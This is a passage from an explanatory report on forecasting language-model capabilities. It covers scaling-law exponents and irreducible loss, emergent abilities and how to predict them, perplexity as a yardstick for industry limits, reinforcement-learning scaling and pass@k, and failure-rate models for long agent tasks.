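The figures for data apply only to the part of the excess loss that comes from limited data. That part is half of the total at Liu and Gore's best allocation, so doubling the data without enlarging the model would cut the total excess loss by about 10%, not 21%.

The theories also imply different effects from a shortage of text. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, only more text can reveal fainter correlations. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps is the limit instead, so repeating a dataset that is large and varied enough could continue to lower the loss.

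Training repeatedly on the same text has limits, though. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens, and larger models eventually did worse on new text. Running the same layers several times matched the best loss they could get by enlarging an ordinary model, with 2.2 times less compute. A forecaster who expects developers to run short of text should therefore allow for repetition when applying an exponent measured on fresh text.

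### Does better data change the exponent or the coefficient?

Lowering the coefficient has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. With a compute exponent of 1/6, for example, cutting the coefficient by 10% is equivalent to having (1/0.9)^6, or 1.9, times as much compute. Raising the exponent helps more as compute grows. An increase from 1/6 to 0.18 is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much compute once compute has grown a thousandfold, and 3 times as much once it has grown a millionfold.

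Liu and Gore expect better data to change only the coefficients, but Zou and colleagues predict that removing rare patterns raises the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues derive a different exponent for each text.

The available experiments suggest a change in the coefficient, but they don't test the question well. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) added different amounts of noise to training data and found that lowering the data's quality has a similar effect to reducing its amount. If quality only rescales the amount of data, it changes the coefficient but not the exponent. But adding noise to a text is different from removing its rare patterns, so the result doesn't contradict Zou and colleagues.

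Chen and colleagues trained models on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. Training on the filtered text improved scores on other tasks by a constant factor. This again looks like a change in the coefficient, though it concerns task scores rather than the loss.

The same experiments also changed the architecture, and the results are evidence against fixed exponents. In one design, training starts with a shallower model and copies its middle layers partway through. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute at 10^18 operations and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. This widening gap corresponds to an exponent about 4% higher for the new design. The researchers then trained a model with eight times as much compute as any in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project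 a 2.7-fold compute advantage at 10^25 operations.

This is direct evidence that the gap widens over a more than hundredfold range. It doesn't prove that the gap will keep widening, since effects that fade at larger scales could also produce it. Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each design. When they reused the standard transformer's settings for a modified one, the apparent gain in exponent disappeared, so careless tuning may have hidden such gains in earlier work. By contrast, a new optimizer called Muon saves about the same share of compute at every scale, which is the kind of one-time gain Liu and Gore expect.

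### The experiment that would decide it

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that Cagnetta and colleagues' analysis of their training results ignores irreducible loss. Ignoring it would make the measured exponent too small, as the example of a fit without E showed. Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated γ from total losses, so the prediction and the measurement could agree even if both were too low.

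Liu and Gore suggest another way to reconcile the results: exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early part of training, when a model's predictions are still spread fairly evenly, and 1/3 matches the later part. This can't fully reconcile them if the limit that Cagnetta and colleagues describe holds at every scale. That limit is the lowest loss achievable with a fixed number of tokens, and a single pass is one way to use those tokens. If the lowest achievable loss fell with an exponent of 0.185 while the loss after a single pass fell with an exponent of 1/3, the single-pass loss would eventually drop below the lowest achievable loss, which is impossible. So on any one text, the smaller exponent would have to rise at larger scales, or one of the measurements must be wrong.

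A decisive experiment would compare two versions of the same text, one with many rare patterns removed. Researchers would measure the correlations and frequencies in both versions and publish the exponents that the data-based theories predict. They would then train models on amounts of data spanning at least a factor of 1,000, and tune the settings and fit E separately for each version.

Suppose the predicted exponents are 0.185 and 0.141. Over a thousandfold increase in data, the excess losses would fall to 28% and 38% of their starting values, so the ratio between them would change by about 36%. If Liu and Gore are right, both would fall to 10% and the ratio would stay the same. Liu and Gore call for measuring the coefficients in training runs with controlled changes to the data. The same runs could settle the dispute if the researchers let the exponents vary too.

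Estimating E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, would be the hardest part. Suppose a forecaster measures a loss of 2.10 with some amount of compute and 1.95 with 64 times as much. The exponent is 0.167 if E is 1.80 and 0.113 if E is 1.70. At eight times the starting compute, the two curves differ by only 0.004, which variation between training runs could easily hide. After two more 64-fold increases beyond the second measurement, the curves give losses of 1.84 and 1.80, and 1.80 is the lower limit of the first curve.

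For shorter extrapolations, a forecaster can mostly ignore the theoretical dispute. If the excess loss is now 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce it to 0.072 with an exponent of 0.16 and to 0.066 with one of 0.178. A forecaster can check the fit by fitting the curve to the smaller models and comparing its prediction with the largest model's actual loss. If compute grows ten-thousandfold or more, or if the architecture or training data changes, the forecast should be a range that covers several values of both E and the exponent.

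## Turning a loss forecast into a forecast of one ability

Even a perfect loss forecast isn't enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most skills help with only a few of them. Suppose a skill helps with one token in 20,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 bits to 1. The probability the model gives the right token then rises from 1/32 to 1/2, but the average loss falls by only 4/20,000, or 0.0002 bits, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

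*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. If smaller models showed no other sign of such an ability, nobody could use them to forecast it. Researchers have since argued about whether these abilities really appear suddenly, and have looked for signs they can measure beforehand.

### The quanta model

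In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how a smooth loss curve could consist of many small jumps. They assume that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. The k-th most common quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Models learn the most common quanta first, because those reduce the loss most.

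The shape of the loss curve follows from these assumptions:

- Suppose each token needs one quantum, and lacking it adds the same amount, Δ, to the loss on that token.
- After a model has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss is Δ times the share of tokens that need one of the others. That share is proportional to the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n.
- For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve, n^(−α)/α, so the excess loss falls as n^(−α).

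With α = 1 and Δ = 4 bits, the numbers are:

| Quanta learned | Tokens that need an unlearned quantum | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.024 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0024 bits |

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns a quantum after training on a fixed number of examples that use it. The excess loss then falls with the number of tokens D as D^(−α/(α+1)), by the same argument that Zou and colleagues apply to pattern frequencies.

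The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the exponent for model size, but in the refitted Chinchilla results it is larger. The size exponent of 0.347 implies a data exponent of 0.347/1.347, or 0.258. The fitted value is 0.367.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. As the researchers increased the data from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss fell along a power law, while the networks began to solve one subtask after another, roughly from most to least frequent. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed to meet its assumptions.

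The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode tokens), the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

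They then tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights the smallest model relied on to predict them. One group, for example, contained numbers that continue a sequence. Given how the loss fell with model size, group sizes should have declined with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so any slope between −0.88 and −1.28 would have counted as agreement.

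*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents from a different model of the data, in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. A loss curve with these exponents is therefore not evidence that networks learn skills suddenly.

If the quanta model is right, a forecaster could predict when a skill will appear from how often it helps predict tokens in the training text. If models have learned similar skills after about 2,000 uses, a skill that helps with one token in 10 million should appear after about 20 billion tokens. But nobody has a reliable way to list the quanta in real text or count their uses. The quanta model also treats quanta as independent, although many skills build on others, the way long division builds on subtraction.

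### Scores that make steady gains look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has L tokens, the model gets each right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of 50 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 50 are right |
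|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the success rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 problems on a test, in which case it would seem unable to do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exactly correct answers counted, the models seemed to acquire both abilities suddenly. When the researchers instead counted the token changes needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

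They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score that uses the model's probabilities.

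*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes, and objects that part of the BIG-Bench analysis used a very strict threshold for counting an ability as emergent. A practical objection is that exact match is often the score that matters to users, because someone who dials a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. A jump in exact match is therefore a real change in what the model is good for.

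In such cases, a forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy per token and then convert the result into a success rate on whole answers. Suppose the error rate per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the latest two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. After two more tenfold increases, the error rate should be 1.25%. If errors are independent, the success rate on 50-token answers should then be 0.9875^50, or 53%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which would make the success rate higher. The method fails if the accuracy per token jumps.

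### Jumps that depend on the training run

Accuracy per token does sometimes jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and has to continue it.

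They tracked the probability that the model gave the correct next token, a continuous measure that avoids Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

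The jumps coincided with changes in attention. To continue the repeated sequence, some attention heads (the units that carry out attention in a layer) have to attend to the previous token, and others have to find the earlier copy. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck. Two other tasks, completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to, gave similar results.

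Experiments on artificial data suggest why such patterns are hard to find. Small transformers had to predict bits, each of which was the parity of a few bits in an earlier row. With rows of 8 bits, they learned every version of the task, but with 32 bits they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps, except for the simplest patterns. In another task, each cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards those three cells, the models began to improve after only about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

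*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same kind of randomness in transformers trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The researchers could make the score rise smoothly with model size or jump, depending on which random seeds they picked.

This is a problem for forecasts based on one training run per model size, which is usually all that developers of large models have. If three of ten runs score 90% and seven score 5%, the average is 30.5%, a score that none of them got. Estimating the chance that a run succeeds is more useful than estimating the average score. If 30% of runs succeed at one size, 60% at the next and 90% at the one after, a forecaster could reasonably predict that a still larger model will very probably have the ability.

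Baherwani and colleagues caution that they tested only language models with fewer than a billion parameters, on simple tasks. A more complex ability may depend on many attention patterns, and nobody knows whether the randomness would average out or add up.

### Whether models learn skills in the same order

If models acquired skills in a fixed order, a forecaster could predict a model's next skill from the ones it already has. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call such an order the implicit curriculum. They tested for it in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. Their 91 tasks were 53 simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

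For each task, the researchers recorded when a model's accuracy first passed 80% during the first trillion tokens of training. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning and multistep arithmetic. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders.

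The order depends partly on the definition. The agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They point out that a weak model can pass such a relative threshold without performing well at the task, which is a fair reason to prefer the fixed one.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite came after both of its parts, as expected. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both.

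In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) questions whether the order reflects such dependencies. Wang reanalysed the released data on four models from three families, using 29 tasks and 46 links between a composite and one of its parts. At first, the order of linked tasks seemed more consistent across models than the order of unrelated simple tasks. But every linked pair included a composite, and composites tend to be harder. "RUNNING" could come late in different models simply because it is hard.

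Wang therefore compared each composite with its own parts and with simple tasks that it doesn't use. Agreement was 2.9 percentage points higher for the composite's own parts by one measure of learning speed, and 6.8 points lower by another. Both differences were small enough to be due to which composites happened to be in the sample. So the shared order may mostly reflect difficulty. A forecaster can still use it for tasks like those tested, but has little reason to expect a model to learn a new composite soon after learning its parts.

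Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out composites. They assumed that tasks with similar internal representations have similar curves, and their predictions had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. But they computed each representation from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method needs a model that can already do the task at least some of the time. This means it can reconstruct when an ability arose but can't predict an ability that no model has yet.

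### Forecasting a jump from inside the network

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closer to a real forecast. The ability it covers is induction, continuing a passage by copying from earlier in the text. For example, after "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In the known mechanism, an attention head in an early layer records which token came before each token, and a head in a later layer uses this record to find the earlier passage. The early-layer head usually forms before the ability appears, so it can act as an early warning.

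Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs in which the first part passed a fixed threshold earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before induction appeared. The best rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

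Howe then fixed the rule before training new models. The rule was that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, so a warning at step 5,500 gave a forecast of steps 6,325 to 6,625. The forecasts were right for all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a new language.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms on these models. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without copying. In this language, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire induction. Adding a requirement for an early behavioural sign of copying eliminated the false alarms and gave about 1,900 steps of warning in the runs that did acquire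 induction.

The delay between the warning and the ability also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate (the size of the training steps) multiplied the delay by 2.27, and halving the number of examples per step multiplied it by 2.35. Forecasting with a ratio worked better than assuming a fixed delay. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning, and forecasts based on this ratio were right for all five runs at a new learning rate.

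The first part also formed before the ability in the public models Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. The version of OLMo-2 saved after 1 billion tokens had the first part but not the ability, and the version saved after 21 billion had the ability. Public model families have too few runs with the same settings to test how precise forecasts for individual runs are.

This is the best evidence so far that someone can forecast an ability that appears abruptly. The forecast required knowing the mechanism behind the ability, which researchers had worked out by studying models that already had it. For most abilities people want to forecast, such as finding a new kind of software vulnerability, nobody knows which part of the model to watch.

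### Predicting benchmark scores

Forecasters more often skip the mechanism and predict scores in two steps. They forecast the loss from compute, then use smaller models to fit a curve that relates loss to the benchmark score. The second step can magnify small errors in the first. Suppose the true relation is an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^((L − 1.90)/0.02))

At a loss of 1.90 the score is 50%. If the loss forecast is off by 0.02, or about 1%, the score could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The curve is also hard to fit in advance. At a loss of 2.00 the score is 0.7%, so small models with losses above that would all seem to score zero, and a forecaster could learn almost nothing from them about where the rise begins.

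*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on attempts to predict task performance from loss. The results closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of predictions from small models, lists several ways scores depart from a steady trend. Some scores jump, some get worse as models grow, and some get worse before they get better. Better metrics remove only part of this irregularity.

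Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they reach the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. So loss is a reasonable guide to the capabilities of the next model in a family if the developer keeps the data fixed. It is a much poorer guide for comparing models from different developers, because each developer uses its own data.

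A forecaster can check the second step the same way as a loss curve, by predicting the largest existing model's score from the smaller models' scores. If the prediction misses by 15 points, the forecast for the next model should have a range at least that wide. If the benchmark scores are all near zero, a continuous measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, may show progress sooner.

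### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

The link between loss and ability became a policy question in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that comparing developers' models by loss should also inform shared safety standards. The post uses perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A loss of 1 bit per token is a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stanciuc (2026) covered the post in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

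According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on OpenAI's main evaluation text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The drop from 0.76 to the middle of that range is 0.07, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The expectation is plausible, but it extrapolates from a few past models, and Pachocki doesn't specify which abilities will appear.

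On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure.

A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on compute, accounts for more efficient training. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with half the compute, a compute limit allows a stronger model than before, but a perplexity limit does not. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

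In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate on the measure but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki's own post acknowledges part of this, noting that writing out a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its perplexity.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in perplexity by comparing public-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best public-weight models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on how far perplexity can improve could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading private models.

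Kaplan also replies that the measure is easy to game. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss tracks capability only when the training data stay the same, which suggests one way to do it. A developer could add more code to the training data and leave out text that resembles the evaluation set. The model would get better at programming while its perplexity on the evaluation text stayed above the limit. Regulators could keep the evaluation text secret or use several kinds of text, but they would still be comparing models trained on different data.

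Kaplan also expects limits on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Ivanov's estimate comes from a period when developers could also improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would have more reason to focus on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so progress at a fixed perplexity could be faster than the 52% suggests.

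## Allowing for reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning

Most of the theories so far describe a learner that fits a fixed set of examples. Since 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers rather than text prediction, and from letting models reason at length before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and they change as it learns.

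The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and that this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

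### How a reward changes the function

The usual method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. One round of training works like this:

- The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
- The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
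- The training software subtracts the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
- Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.
- The updated model answers the next problems.

The reward doesn't indicate which steps of an answer were good, so a correct answer makes its whole chain of thought more likely, including any useless steps. The useful steps become distinguishable from the useless ones only over many problems.

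Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution under this penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. If the factor is 1,000, a success rate of one in a hundred becomes 91%, but a rate of one in a million becomes 0.1%.

### More abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

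Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, which has had only pretraining, solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second:

| Attempts, k | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that current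 reinforcement learning methods narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved from a 2024 maths competition. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one answer had a valid chain of reasoning. The sample is small, but the result on programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests, supports the same conclusion. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) still treats pass@k at large k as an imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

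Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 that longer training does widen the range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training one model on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

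Solving a wider range of problems doesn't prove that the model acquired a new method. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 rises from 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

They also looked for new strategies directly. After training, 12.7% of one model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the approaches were new, because an approach that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

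The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to examine in chess, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives each legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on human games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally with rewards for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, they sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but they also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

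The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' account of the mechanism, since most of the measured gains start from something the base model did at least occasionally. But to anyone who uses the model, an ability that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to nine in ten is new. So a forecaster needs to know how rarely a base model can succeed at a task and still improve with training.

### Why the starting success rate matters

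Cheng and colleagues' runs used 512 problems per step with 16 answers each, or about 1.6 million answers over 200 steps. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all score zero after the software subtracts their average, and those answers don't change the weights. With a success rate of one in a hundred on every problem, the model would produce about 82 correct answers in the first step. With a rate of one in a million, it would produce one correct answer every 122 steps on average, and fewer than two in the whole run.

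Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation:

| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

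The models also differ in size and training, so the starting rate isn't the only possible cause. But Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing from its own attempts. After Clay and colleagues trained it on the quotation until it succeeded 43% of the time, training with the same rewards raised its success rate to 100%.

Partial credit can help a lot. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10% when the reward measured how close its text came to the quotation. On a competition maths problem, another model went from 3.9% to 10% with a reward for the final answer alone, and to 92% with credit for five intermediate results. Clay and colleagues conclude that such rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but their experiments support a weaker claim, because the successes started from rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. A version of the maths model trained to avoid the answer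 earned more partial credit over time but still never solved the problem. Someone also had to know the solution to design the partial credit.

Training on easier problems is another way for a model to learn to solve problems it rarely gets right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new composite abilities by improving at sub-tasks they can already solve. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, without having seen a correct full solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise proposes training on progressively harder problems to get past the base model's limits. This works for the same reason as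 in the shuffling task, where short lists made long ones learnable.

Nobody has established a general threshold for how much probability a model must give good answers before reinforcement learning can work. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-N sampling (writing N answers and keeping the best) can succeed only if the model gives good answers enough probability, but it doesn't establish the minimum for reinforcement learning.

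### Scaling curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with compute during reinforcement learning. They fitted this formula to the share of held-out maths problems a model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 61%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score is then 43% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 16,000 and 59% after 64,000.

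Late in training, the distance to the ceiling A shrinks roughly as C^(−B), so this part of the curve resembles the power law for excess loss. But A depends partly on the training method, whereas the irreducible loss depends only on the text. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. A fitted ceiling is therefore a limit for one model, one set of problems and one method, and a forecast based on it can fail as soon as engineers improve the method.

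In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. This is good evidence that the curve extrapolates well for one stable method, but the test covered only a doubling of compute.

Cheng and colleagues also extended two runs to nearly twice the compute they had used for fitting. They compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths benchmarks but less so for coding and planning.

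The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because a score of 40% that gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach the maximum of 100% after six such increases. Over a limited range, though, Shen and colleagues linked the line to pretraining. In their chess models, lower pretraining loss went with a higher score after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

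### Long tasks and a constant failure rate

The simplest model of long reasoning and of agents' work on computers treats steps like the tokens of an exact-match answer. Each step fails with the same probability h, and any failure ruins the task, so the chance of completing n steps is (1 − h)^n, or about e^(−hn). Setting this to one half gives

n = ln 2/h

With an error rate per step of h = 1%, the model completes 69 steps half the time. Halving h to 0.5% doubles the length to 139. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. For example, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length by ten.

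Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the model to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. A constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, so the real gap is larger than predicted.

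In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A Weibull curve, which has an extra number k for how the failure rate changes over time, fitted METR's data with k below 1 for every model. That would mean the rate falls as a task goes on. Typical values were about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% length of 10 hours, the choice of curve makes a large difference:

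| Required success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% length is about 20 times longer. Ord calls the 99% lengths deeply uncertain.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that these fits can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 1 per hour. Average success is then 64% on one-hour tasks and 34% on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 64% would predict 16% at four hours, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

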